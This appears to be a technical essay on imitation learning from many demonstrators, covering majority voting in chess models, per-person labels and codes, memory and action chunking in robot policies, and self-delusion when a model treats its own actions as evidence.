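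One participant's account is more informative than the success rate. Sometimes the participant spent the full ten minutes reading ten pages of notes that gave no clear next step. The best turns had a clear task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which the participant could do without understanding the whole problem. The volunteers had the whole history but couldn't always absorb it in time. A designer who relies on the state to carry a plan from one imitated person to the next therefore needs to check that the policy can use what the state records. A short note saying what to do next may be more useful than a complete log.

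### When a vote beats every voter

The strongest case for mixing people comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in games between human players. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, a second from players up to 1,300 and a third from players up to 1,500. The training data listed the moves of each game but did not show the board or state the rules.

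The researchers then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move, which works like a vote among the players in the data. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1,500, well above those of any player they had learned from.

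Suppose each player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time, and their mistakes are spread over many other moves, none of which any player chooses more than 10% of the time. A system that imitates a random player plays the best move 40% of the time, while a system that takes a vote plays it every time, because no single mistake is as common as the best move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the vote is necessary to beat the best player. If every player is equally likely to be the one imitated in every position, plain sampling gets the average of the players' results, which can't be better than the best player's. The proof covers separate decisions. It doesn't extend to whole episodes, because the absentminded driver gets a better average result by tossing a coin at each exit than by following either of his fixed plans.

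In real games, the vote helped most in a few positions. Using one model's games, the researchers estimated that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on an average move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched a strong chess program's top choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make one bad mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

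The third model didn't become better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players' mistakes were too similar. Moves in common positions varied less among players rated up to 1,500 than in the two weaker groups. A later experiment showed that the model's small size alone didn't keep it from playing much above 1,500. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained copies of these three models on grandmasters' games, along with copies of a fourth model of the same size that had originally learned from players of all ratings. The copies of the fourth model played much better than the others.

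Each chess model's input includes all the earlier moves, so its prediction can give more weight to players who would have made them, as in the history-based draw. Zhang and colleagues found signs that their network represents who is playing. At low temperature, its choice is therefore closer to a vote among the players who fit the game so far, so the chess models don't show that a vote works if it ignores the past.

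Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the role of independent mistakes more directly. They invented a world of fictional facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them and were wrong about the rest. When each expert knew 20% of the facts and made different random mistakes, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

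Voting does worse than imitating a random person when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of drivers misjudge the speed of an approaching motorcycle in the same way, imitating a random driver gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, while a majority vote of all the drivers gives it every time.

### Letting the situation choose the person

People often make similar mistakes when they talk about things they don't understand. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than everyone it learned from if people write mainly about what they know.

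Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each gets 60%. Suppose also that the lawyer gave 95% of the recorded answers to legal questions, and the doctor gave 95% of the recorded answers to medical questions. A system that imitates people in these proportions gets 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 87%, without any voting.

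This is the state-based draw. Abreu and colleagues give the exact condition for two experts, a and b. Write r(a) for how well expert a does on a question, and g(a) for the probability that an answer to it in the data comes from expert a. The system can do better than both experts only if

average of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0.

Experts who answer a question more often must also tend to answer it better. In the simulations, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts were enough to train a nearly perfect model, as long as there were many of them and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

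The condition can easily fail outside a library. Drivers who skid often account for a large share of recorded skids, and they may be worse than average at recovering from one. The state-based draw would then tend to pick less skilled drivers during a skid, when skill matters most.

Frisoni and colleagues trained a separate chess model on the games of each of ten grandmasters, then joined the best five into one model. A small routing network, which they trained on recorded games, sets how much each of the five contributes depending on the position. The combined model worked best when it used two of the five at a time.

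The original model scored 54 out of 100 against the weakest setting of a standard chess program, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The single-grandmaster models scored between 58 and 66, and the combined model scored about 69. The combined model also beat a model trained on all the grandmasters' games together, and combined models whose five parts had learned from random mixtures of the games. So changing players during a game worked better than using the best single player, and training each part on one real person's games helped.

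These results are limited evidence about switching between people in general. An illegal move lost the game at once, and the single-grandmaster models made one in roughly 13% to 22% of games, so part of the improvement might come from fewer illegal moves. The grandmasters were also very similar. On average, a model trained on one grandmaster predicted 48.3% of that player's moves in new games, and models trained on the others predicted 46.6%. Their plans were much less likely to clash than those of bold and careful drivers. A chess position also shows most of what the next player needs to know, so one grandmaster can usually continue another's game.

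### Keeping the plan and removing the mistakes

Voting has one safety advantage over all the random draws. In the example with one reckless person in 100, a vote among everybody is never reckless, so the chances of an irreversible act and of five reckless steps in a row are both zero. This holds only if everyone is included in the vote. In a state that mostly reckless people reach, such as driving at twice the speed limit, a network trained on recordings will output the majority choice of reckless people. Voting is unlikely to lead the system into such a state, but a faulty speedometer could.

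A vote at every step can also produce a course of action that no voter wants. Suppose three cooks would each salt a stew twice. The first would add salt at the beginning and in the middle, the second at the beginning and at the end, and the third in the middle and at the end. At each stage, two of the three want to add salt, so if they vote, they salt the stew three times. This happens even though no cook made a mistake, because each cook's choice at one stage depended on that cook's choices at the other stages, and the vote treated each stage separately.

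Voting also loses the quantilizer's guarantee that no trajectory becomes much more likely than it was among people. If the most popular action has a probability of 0.4 at each of ten steps, a blind redraw takes all ten most popular actions about once in 9,500 episodes, while a vote takes them every time. This is harmless if each popular action is good regardless of the others, which is roughly true when people answer unrelated factual questions. It is riskier when the actions are parts of different plans.

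Other people can choose who acts instead of choosing each action, which uses their judgement without breaking up a plan. The leader rule in the robot experiment does roughly this. A worker who keeps agreeing with the others stays in control and can carry out several actions in a row. Leaders reached the kettle in 102 seconds, against 166 for randomly chosen workers. Lasecki and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, although times varied widely. On the spreadsheet, leaders averaged 78 seconds and random workers 100, a difference that could be due to chance. A drawback of the rule is that somebody with an unusual but better plan would seldom get to lead.

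A designer can also remove random mistakes while imitating only one person in each episode. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an expert usually acts correctly and otherwise picks at random, a model of that expert can outperform the expert when sampled at low temperature. The designer would draw one person for the whole episode and always take that person's most likely action. With the milder bold and careful drivers, this would cut the share of crossings in which the car enters and then stops from 9% to zero, and half of all drives would still be careful.

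This removes occasional mistakes but strengthens habits. A person who is reckless at 1% of steps in every situation would never act recklessly, while one who is reckless at 60% of steps would always do so. The designer would still need to vet the people and have a policy that can tell them apart.

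## Building a policy that stays with one person

If the recordings identify who was acting, a designer can keep the policy with one person by giving the network that person's identity as an input. If they don't, the network can learn to sort whole recordings into types, or infer the person from what has happened so far in the episode. A cruder method, common in robotics, is to have the policy commit to a short run of actions at a time.

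### When the recordings identify people

The simplest method attaches a label i to each recording and trains the network to predict the action from the state and the label. Training maximizes

Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, i),

summed over all recorded steps. To run the policy, the designer picks a label at random, according to each person's share of the population, and keeps it for the whole episode. With enough data, this is the fixed draw. Cohen's household numbers work in the same way.

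The method fails if the network does not use the label. The designer can measure the network's error as the average of −ln(probability it gave to the recorded action). For the bold and careful drivers, who go with probability 0.9 and 0.1, the lowest possible error is 0.69 nats per action without labels and 0.33 with them. If the designer swaps the labels on some recordings kept out of training, a good network's error rises to 2.08. If the error does not change, the network is not using the label.

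A label can also cover more than one person or too few situations. If two people share an account, the policy learns a mixture of both. No careful driver has been in the middle of the junction, so a network given a careful driver's label will probably do what the bold drivers did there.

Each person also has to supply enough data, though in chess this can be a small amount. Maia-2, a program that imitates human players, takes a player's strength as an input. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that this captures the typical play of people at one level, not any individual's style. Maia4All, described in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), gives each player an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns and uses as a label. It first learns embeddings for a pool of players with about 2,500 games each. For a new player, it finds the most similar players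 in the pool, starts from their embeddings, and adjusts from there using as few as 20 games. An earlier program needed 5,000 games per player before it improved on a model of typical players.

With 20 games, Maia4All predicted over 1.9 percentage points more of a new player's moves. The gain is probably small because players of similar strength choose the same move in most positions. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* criticizes this measure because counting correct predictions doesn't show whether a program varies its play as much as the person does.

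### Learning a code for each trajectory

If the data doesn't name the people in it, training can produce its own labels. The policy gets an extra input c, called a code, which might be a number from 1 to 3. The system draws a code at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The designer hopes that each code will come to represent one kind of person.

The best-known version builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other, a discriminator and the policy. The discriminator learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the recorded ones, while the policy learns to produce pairs the discriminator can't tell apart from them. Ideally, the policy ends up in each state, and takes each action there, as often as people do. By Derman and Strauch's theorem, a policy with no memory can achieve that while constantly switching between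 people, so GAIL doesn't reward the policy for staying with one person.

Simply adding a code doesn't help, because the policy can ignore it at no cost. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, therefore added a third network, Q, which guesses the code from the behaviour. The policy gets a bonus when the guess is good:

L = average of ln Q(c | τ) + H(c).

Here H(c) is the entropy of the codes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, which is ln 2 for two equally common codes. If the policy ignores the code, Q can only guess, the average of ln Q is −ln 2 at best, and the bonus is zero. If the behaviour always gives the code away, the bonus reaches its maximum of ln 2. The full training problem is

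min over π and Q, max over D: E_policy[ln D(s, a)] + E_people[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁L − λ₂H(π),

where E is an average, D(s, a) is the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the policy, H(π) is the randomness of the policy's actions, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each bonus.

In one test, three unlabelled experts each traced a different circle on a 2D plane. A behaviour clone drifted off course. GAIL drew circles but learned an average of the three experts. InfoGAIL separated the experts and reproduced each circle with its own code. Li and colleagues also trained InfoGAIL on human driving in a racing simulator, where different codes produced different driving styles.

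Processing whole trajectories took too much computation, so Q received only one state and action at a time. This is a limitation when a person's style shows only over many steps. One action at a junction gives about half the information needed to tell a bold driver from a careful one, while ten actions give almost all of it. If one driver always repeated the previous choice and another always alternated, both would go half the time, so a single action would not help tell them apart.

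The bonus can also produce caricatures. Suppose the junctions look identical, and the policy goes with probability p under one code and 1 − p under the other. The car goes half the time overall whatever p is, so a discriminator given one action at a time can't distinguish the policy from the recordings. The code bonus is ln 2 − h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of a single action, and the randomness bonus is proportional to h(p). Their total is linear in h(p), so it is highest when h(p) is as small or as large as possible. If the code bonus weighs more, the policy learns one driver who always goes and one who never does. If the randomness bonus weighs more, the policy goes half the time under both codes, and the code has no effect. The real drivers' probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, are never the single best answer. A discriminator given whole drives would detect the caricatures, because real bold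 drivers sometimes wait.

A useful code may still stand for something other than a person. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) lets the code change within a trajectory, so its codes mark parts of the task, such as approaching an object or picking it up. Keeping the code fixed for the whole trajectory prevents this, but the code could still represent the route or the weather during the recording.

### Continuing a particular driver's style

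A random code works for a new episode but not for one already under way. For example, a traffic simulator may start with a car from a real recording and then let the policy control it. If the real driver was tailgating, a random code may make the car start driving cautiously.

In *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017) used a network to infer the style code from the driving before the handover. The network assigns a style to each recorded step, and the policy keeps the most common one. Their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, rewards the policy when the same network can recover the code from the policy's own driving.

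This lets the network succeed without learning anything about style, because it now assigns the codes that it later has to recover. If it gives every driver code 3, it always recovers the code correctly. This happened in training until the researchers added a bonus for using all the codes equally often. When the bonus had a large weight, the codes started to match the real styles.

The bonus assumes that all styles are equally common. With four codes and one reckless driver in 100, it would tend to split the 99 ordinary drivers into four groups and put the reckless driver in one of those groups. A designer who wants to find rare, dangerous drivers would need a different target for how often each code occurs. Kuefler and Kochenderfer left this to future work.

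They tested the method on simulated drivers on an oval track, with four styles: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating. Their measure of how well the codes matched the styles is about 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect match. Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38 and InfoGAIL 0.16, while an ordinary classifier trained on the true labels scored 0.95. Recording who is driving, where possible, is therefore likely to help much more than a better way of guessing.

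Keeping the right style also doesn't guarantee good driving. Another method compressed the earlier driving into a code and trained the policy by ordinary prediction. According to a later account of the experiment, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), this policy matched the original drivers' speed about as well as Burn-InfoGAIL did. But it was off the road at 76% of steps, compared with 7% for Burn-InfoGAIL. Each training recording lasted only five seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a style would persist through a real journey.

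More recently, *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (2025) infers an embedding from a recorded trajectory and uses it as an input to the policy. On three simulated walking and hopping robots, each with recordings at three skill levels, the policy reproduced a trajectory's score almost as well as a policy given the true skill level. Because this test compares only scores, it can't show whether the policy distinguishes a bold driver from a careful one with the same score.

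Estimating skill from recordings also doesn't establish which label means "expert". *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) presents a method that learns from demonstrators of different ability without knowing who is good. The method still needs an expert to answer at least one question to identify the "expert" label, because the labels would fit the recordings equally well if they were swapped.

### Inferring the person from the history

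A policy that sees the whole history needs neither names nor codes. Training maximizes

Σ ln π(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ),

and when the policy runs, its own past states and actions take the place of the recorded ones. A perfect network would learn the history-based draw.

In the robomimic study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested how much memory helps when several people supply the data. They collected 200 demonstrations of each task from one experienced operator and, for most tasks, another 300 from six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced). They compared ordinary behaviour cloning with a version that carries a running summary of the past from step to step. The table gives success rates in simulation.

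| Task | One operator, no memory | One operator, memory | Six operators, no memory | Six operators, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can to another bin | 95.3% | 100% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 78.7% | 84.0% | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3% | 71.3% | 11.3% | 65.3% |

On the first two tasks, memory helped much more with six operators than with one, as expected if the network uses the past to tell people apart. But on the third task, it added 54 points in both cases. Memory also helps with a single operator's pauses and unrecorded plans, so a large gain from memory doesn't prove that the policy is tracking a person.

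For the square nut, Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced operators to 100 from the experienced ones. Success fell from 58.7% to 46.7% for the policy without memory but rose from 66.0% to 73.3% for the one with it. Memory may have let the policy tell operators apart, so it could learn from the weaker ones without copying their habits when it imitated the better ones. The extra data alone might also explain the rise, and the researchers didn't check whether each run resembled a single operator.

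### Averaged actions

Memory is not enough if the network can output only one action. If it learns to minimize its average squared error, it will steer straight at an obstacle that some people pass on the left and others on the right. Even a network with perfect memory has this problem at the first step, because the person it is imitating hasn't yet shown a preference. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced their network's mixture of possible actions with a single prediction, success on the six-operator data fell, with a 58% drop for the hammer.

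The Behavior Transformer avoids averaging by grouping all recorded actions into clusters and giving each cluster a probability. *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer* (Sheebaelhamd, Tschannen and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy that instead predicts several weighted bell curves over possible actions. This policy completed an average of 3.84 out of 4 tasks in a simulated kitchen, compared with 3.07 for the Behavior Transformer.

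At each step, the policy picks one curve at random and then draws an action from it. It no longer averages, but it may switch curves from one step to the next, and only the history keeps it on the same course. Narrowing every curve raised success by about 7% in the kitchen but does nothing to prevent these switches. In a toy task with several equally common routes, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues got cleaner paths by finding the peaks of the combined distribution and sampling from those.

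They also scored policies on diversity, using the entropy of the order in which a policy completes its tasks. A high score rules out a policy that always does the same thing, but switching between people can also raise it. Over three junctions, the sequences of "go" and "wait" have an entropy of 1.57 nats under the fixed draw, which is better at staying with one person, and 2.08 under the blind redraw. A designer should therefore compare the policy's diversity with that of the recordings rather than simply maximize it.

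### Copying the last action

In many recordings, the best predictor of the next action is the previous one. Suppose a camera records ten steps a second, and a driver waits at the line for five seconds and then drives for five. A network that always repeats the last action is right at 98 of the 99 steps that have a predecessor, and wrong only when the driver sets off. When it controls the car, it waits at the line forever, because its last action was always to wait.

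Researchers call this error causal confusion, and Zeng and colleagues say it is why most robot policies have such short memories. A policy with this error can look like one that stays with one person, because in both cases the past strongly predicts the next action. They behave differently when the history contains an exception. After ten "go"s and then one "wait", a policy that infers the driver from the whole history still goes with probability 0.9, while a policy that copies its last action waits. The copying policy also ignores the size of the gap in the traffic.

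Hiding past actions from the policy doesn't fully solve the problem, because the state may reveal them. In the robomimic study, when networks worked from exact object positions, adding readings of the arm's joints and the gripper's speed cut success by 49% to 88%. Mandlekar and colleagues suspected that the networks had overfitted to information they didn't need. Speed shows what the robot was just doing, so copying past actions may have contributed to the drop, though they didn't test for this. Hiding actions can also remove information the policy needs. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues give their policy past states but not its own past actions, and at three identical junctions those inputs wouldn't show whether such a policy had been going or waiting.

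Zeng and colleagues used one image-processing network for the two latest frames and another for the whole history. During training, they blanked out the first network's output 30% of the time, so the policy had to learn from the history and couldn't rely only on the latest frames.

They then tried longer histories on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. The robot carried out two actions before looking again. Lengthening the history from 2 frames to 8 raised the success rate from 50% to 90% with the pills and from 60% to 85% with the bag. With 12 frames, the rate fell to 75% on both tasks, perhaps because longer histories need more data. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the drop could be due to chance.

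Correcting the robot's mistakes did not make up for its lack of memory. In a simulated furniture task, Zeng and colleagues used an automated demonstrator with memory to add 40 corrections in each of three rounds. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but a robot that saw two frames still lined up the table leg repeatedly without picking it up. The corrections also depended on events that the robot couldn't see.

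### Committing to several actions at a time

Action chunking makes a policy more consistent without a longer history. The network predicts the next k actions together, and training maximizes

Σ ln π(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | sₜ).

When the policy runs, it samples all k actions as one sequence, carries out the first few, and then takes a new observation. Many robots do this with a diffusion policy, which starts with a sequence of random numbers and removes the noise in stages until a plausible movement remains. This lets it represent several different movements without averaging them.

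In the junction example, a chunk that includes both entering and crossing prevents the car from starting as a bold driver and stopping as a careful one. If the chunk ends between the two decisions, the car can still switch. Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem in the simulated kitchen when the robot saw only two frames and looked again after very few actions. It reached towards a light switch, changed course for a knob and hit something. Kitchen demonstrators did the tasks in different orders, so both movements were reasonable at that point.

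Chunking can stop a robot from switching back and forth between two movements, but chunks are too short to preserve a driver's temperament for a whole journey. The longest that Zeng and colleagues mention last between half a second and a second. A policy that saw only the present and chose a new driver to imitate after each chunk would do so dozens of times a minute.

Chunking also improves performance for reasons unrelated to staying with one person. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with a robot that chose at random, at every step, how old an observation to act on. It then took the action that a chunk drawn from that observation would contain for the current step. Successive actions came from different chunks, so the robot never committed to a plan.

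| Method | 90 household tasks | Hanging a tool |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the latest observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action from an observation of fixed age | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action from an observation of random age | 93.6% | 71.8% |

Using observations of random ages worked better than chunks on the household tasks and nearly as well on the tool task. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunks help mainly because older observations suit people's delayed reactions and contain fewer of the robot's own errors, and because predictions from observations of different ages work like a group of models. They report the same pattern for robomimic's six-operator recordings. So even with several demonstrators, higher success with chunks isn't evidence that the robot is imitating one of them at a time.

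### How long to commit

While a robot carries out a run of actions, it can't react to anything new. If a cyclist appears just after a car commits to a one-second run, the car responds up to a second late. Zeng and colleagues found that when a robot sees only two frames and learns from people, its success usually rises as the runs get longer and then falls. With 200 human demonstrations of the furniture task, runs of six actions worked best for a robot that saw two frames, and runs of one or two worked best for a robot that saw 16 or 20. With 1,000 automated demonstrations, the best policy with a long history and short runs succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with two frames.

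Several recent methods vary how long the robot acts before replanning during an episode. The method in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) replans sooner when the robot grasps or places an object. *PACE* (2026) replans at points where the planned movement slows down. These points may be safer places to change course, but people often pause there, and policies with short memories imitate pauses badly.

Other methods take a new observation at every step but tie the new plan to the old one. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) trains a second network to choose between actions from the newest plan and actions from earlier ones. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) starts each new plan from a noisy copy of the last. Zeng and colleagues object that tying new actions to old ones always makes the robot less responsive, so the designer still has to choose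 between consistency and reaction speed.

A label or code held for the whole episode largely avoids this choice. The policy can replan from a new observation at every step and still imitate the same person, because the label stays the same. If it is imitating a careful driver, it can brake as soon as a cyclist appears, as that driver would. The designer can choose the length of each run of actions purely for smooth movement, and give the policy a longer history to capture habits and pauses that the label misses.

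## Keeping apart who the person is and what they know

A label that stays the same for the whole episode preserves a driver's habits, but drivers also differ in what they know. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they can't see. A self-driving car that learns from them without the forecast could take its own high speed as a sign that there is no ice.

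The latent demonstrator therefore combines character, such as boldness or patience, with private knowledge, such as the fact that the road is icy today. An imitator can take on any character, because there is no fact about which driver it really is. But the condition of the road is a fact, and the imitator can't change it by acting like a driver who knows that the road is dry.

We can tell the two apart by checking whether the hidden variable would still change what happens next if the action were held fixed. Once the car goes, the driver's boldness makes no difference to how the traffic responds, but ice on the road could still make the car skid.

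### A prize and a frog

Ortega and colleagues, who coined the term "self-delusion", illustrate it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box has the prize equally often. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

A model trained on these recordings correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2. If it then sees the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty.

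Now suppose the model has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random. If it applies the same formula, it again gets a probability of 1 that the prize is in the chosen box, as it would have if it had picked box 2. The right answer is still 1/2, because the model chose without knowing where the prize was. More recordings wouldn't help, since the model already predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing where the prize is.

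### Two ways to update

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. If somebody who knew θ chose the action, the action is evidence:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

If the system chose the action without knowing θ, the factor P(a | θ) drops out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, meaning that the system set it independently of θ. The system can still learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. In the example, it assigns each box a probability of 1/2 until it sees what is inside.

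After each observation o, the system multiplies its belief in each value of θ by P(o | θ, a). To act, it can use Thompson sampling, drawing θ from these beliefs and acting as an expert who knew θ would. Ortega and colleagues show that this method follows from treating past actions as interventions.

They compared the two formulas on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. They printed three runs of 20 pulls for each formula. When the agent treated its actions as interventions, it settled on the best arm in all three runs. When it treated them as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three, and in one of those it pulled the same bad arm 19 times.

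The system persists because it treats a pull as evidence that the arm is the best one. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so the pull multiplies that arm's odds against any other by six. A pull that gives no reward should divide those odds by three. Together, the two factors double the odds of an arm that has just failed.

The size of the problem depends on where the evidence comes from. Vuorio and colleagues expect the two formulas to give similar behaviour when outcomes reveal most of the hidden facts, but expect large delusions when experts act decisively on what they know and outcomes are noisy.

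### The weather objection

The intervention formula causes a different problem if θ is the driver's temperament. P(o | θ, a) is then the same for bold and careful drivers, so their weights stay at 1/2. Applying the formula to the whole person therefore turns the history-based draw into the blind redraw, and the probability of going at all three identical junctions falls from 0.365 to 0.125.

So a system should treat its own actions as evidence about whom it is imitating, or fix that person in advance, but it should not treat its actions as evidence about the road. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that do update on their own actions. These agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, partly because other agents may be trying to predict them.

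The conflict came up in the 2019 discussion about imitating households. Cohen's proposed system weighted many computer programs, each a possible model of the people, and updated the weights only when people chose the action. The commenter who had asked about names pointed out that two consecutive actions could then come from two different programs. One might model a household in good weather and the other a household in bad weather, so if you asked the system about today's weather twice, you might get two different answers.

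Cohen agreed and proposed sampling consecutive actions jointly, which amounts to drawing one program and keeping it until a person next chooses an action. Each program gets its randomness from a tape of random bits, so a random choice behind one action can also affect later ones.

Cohen conceded that the system's answers before and after a person acts can still conflict, because it updates its weights and draws another program after the action. He expected such conflicts to become rarer over time and thought they should be avoidable, but he didn't yet have a solution.

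Joint sampling also makes the answers consistent without making them true. Drawing one program and keeping it gives the same probabilities as updating on one's own actions, so the system also keeps the weather built into that program. It answers "sunny" both times, with no evidence that the weather is sunny.

### Hold the character and update the facts

A designer can avoid both errors by treating the person's character, c, differently from the facts that people knew, θ.

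1. Draw c from the population at the start and keep it to the end of the episode.
2. Start with beliefs b(θ) that match how common each fact is. After each observation, multiply b(θ) by P(o | θ, a) and rescale. Ignore the system's own choice of action.
3. Take action a with probability Σ b(θ) π(a | s, c, θ), where Σ adds over the possible facts.

If a person who knows the facts steps in, the system should treat their action as evidence about θ. But the system keeps its own c, which closes Cohen's gap as far as character is concerned.

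Suppose half of all days are icy, and drivers know from the forecast which days those are. Bold drivers go with probability 0.9 on dry days and 0.1 on icy ones. Careful drivers go with probability 0.1 on any day. The car doesn't have the forecast. It goes at three junctions in a row, then passes a thermometer whose reading is nine times as likely on an icy day as on a dry one.

| Method | Belief that the road is dry after three "go"s | The same after the reading | Probability of going next |
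|---|---|---|---|
| Own actions as evidence about character and ice | 99.7% | 97.6% | 0.88 |
| Own actions as evidence about neither | 50% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Combined procedure, after drawing a bold driver | 50% | 10% | 0.18 |

The first method makes almost no use of the thermometer. The second handles the ice correctly but keeps changing the driver. This is easier to see when the reading points to a dry road as strongly as it pointed to ice before. Under the second method, the car then goes with probability 0.46 at every junction. Under the combined procedure, it goes with probability 0.82 at every junction if a bold driver was drawn and 0.1 if a careful one was.

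The combined procedure still has a serious weakness. Before the reading, a car that has drawn a bold driver goes half the time, even on icy days, when a real bold driver would go 10% of the time. It acts like a driver picked at random from those who know the road is dry and those who know it is icy. A real driver who had missed the forecast might go slowly or check the temperature, but the recordings contain no such driver.

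The weather question has the same problem. If beliefs are evenly divided, the procedure could still answer "sunny" and then "raining". The system should answer that it can't see outside, but it can learn to do this only if some of the recorded people had no window.

### When character and knowledge go together

The procedure needs separate estimates of how common each character is, how common each fact is, and how each character acts on each fact, but recordings often mix these together.

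Suppose that half of the recorded drives took place on icy days, but only 20% of bold drivers' drives did, perhaps because many of them don't own winter tyres. Suppose also that bold drivers go at the first junction with probability 0.9 on days without ice and 0.1 on icy days. A policy trained with a "bold" label would then go with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. But the designer's choice of label gives no information about today's weather, so the probability should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The policy treats the label as evidence about the weather, which is a kind of self-delusion that is present before it takes any action. To avoid this, the designer has to weight the facts by how common they will be where the system runs, whichever character it draws.

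It can also be impossible to tell character and knowledge apart. A driver who waits at every junction might be careful, or might be bold but know that the road is icy. Both explanations predict the same behaviour for the whole drive. Several drives by the same person on different days would help, because the person's habits would stay much the same while the road conditions changed. Recording the date as well as the driver is therefore useful.

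Some statements seem to describe the person being imitated but are also claims about the world. An imitator that calls itself Maria does little to distort its beliefs about the road. But if it says it checked the brakes this morning, it must not later treat the brakes as checked.

### Training a system to ignore its own guesses

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method for cases where an expert is available. The agent acts without knowing θ, and at each step the expert, who knows θ, shows what they would have done. Training penalizes the agent if it gave the expert's action a low probability, but the episode continues from the agent's own action. Since the agent chose its actions without knowing θ, they contain no evidence about it, and the network learns to ignore them.

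The method doesn't work with recordings alone. Once the agent does something different from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The agent also can't safely switch to a recording in which the expert took that action, because θ may have been different there. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem.

If the system can practise, it can learn from its own failures. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct position in every game. The other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew their positions. The model could learn the ten but had to guess the five, and it then predicted that its guess had opened the padlock. When the model was trained on its own games, with failures marked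 as failures, a measure of this delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mostly learned to take into account that it lacked the code.

The same researchers describe a similar mistake about character, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and the designer asks it to act like a winner. Among random players, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with hearts, so the model starts with diamonds only a third of the time. It chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest, although it would always follow a first diamond with two more.

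Drawing one complete plan at the start doesn't help, because the model would still draw the three-diamond plan with probability 1/3. Retraining the model on its own winning games does help, because each round doubles the odds of starting with diamonds, raising the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to an optimal policy. But a designer who chose imitation for safety would then have a maximizer. Training on all of the system's games, with their true outcomes, corrects false beliefs about the world without selecting for high scores.

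Vuorio and colleagues also let the imitator explore. They train a network to infer the hidden facts from what happens during exploration, where the actions contain no evidence about them. They then use this network to infer what the experts probably knew in each recording, and train the policy on the result. The method assumes that the hidden facts stay the same throughout an episode, as ice might during one drive.

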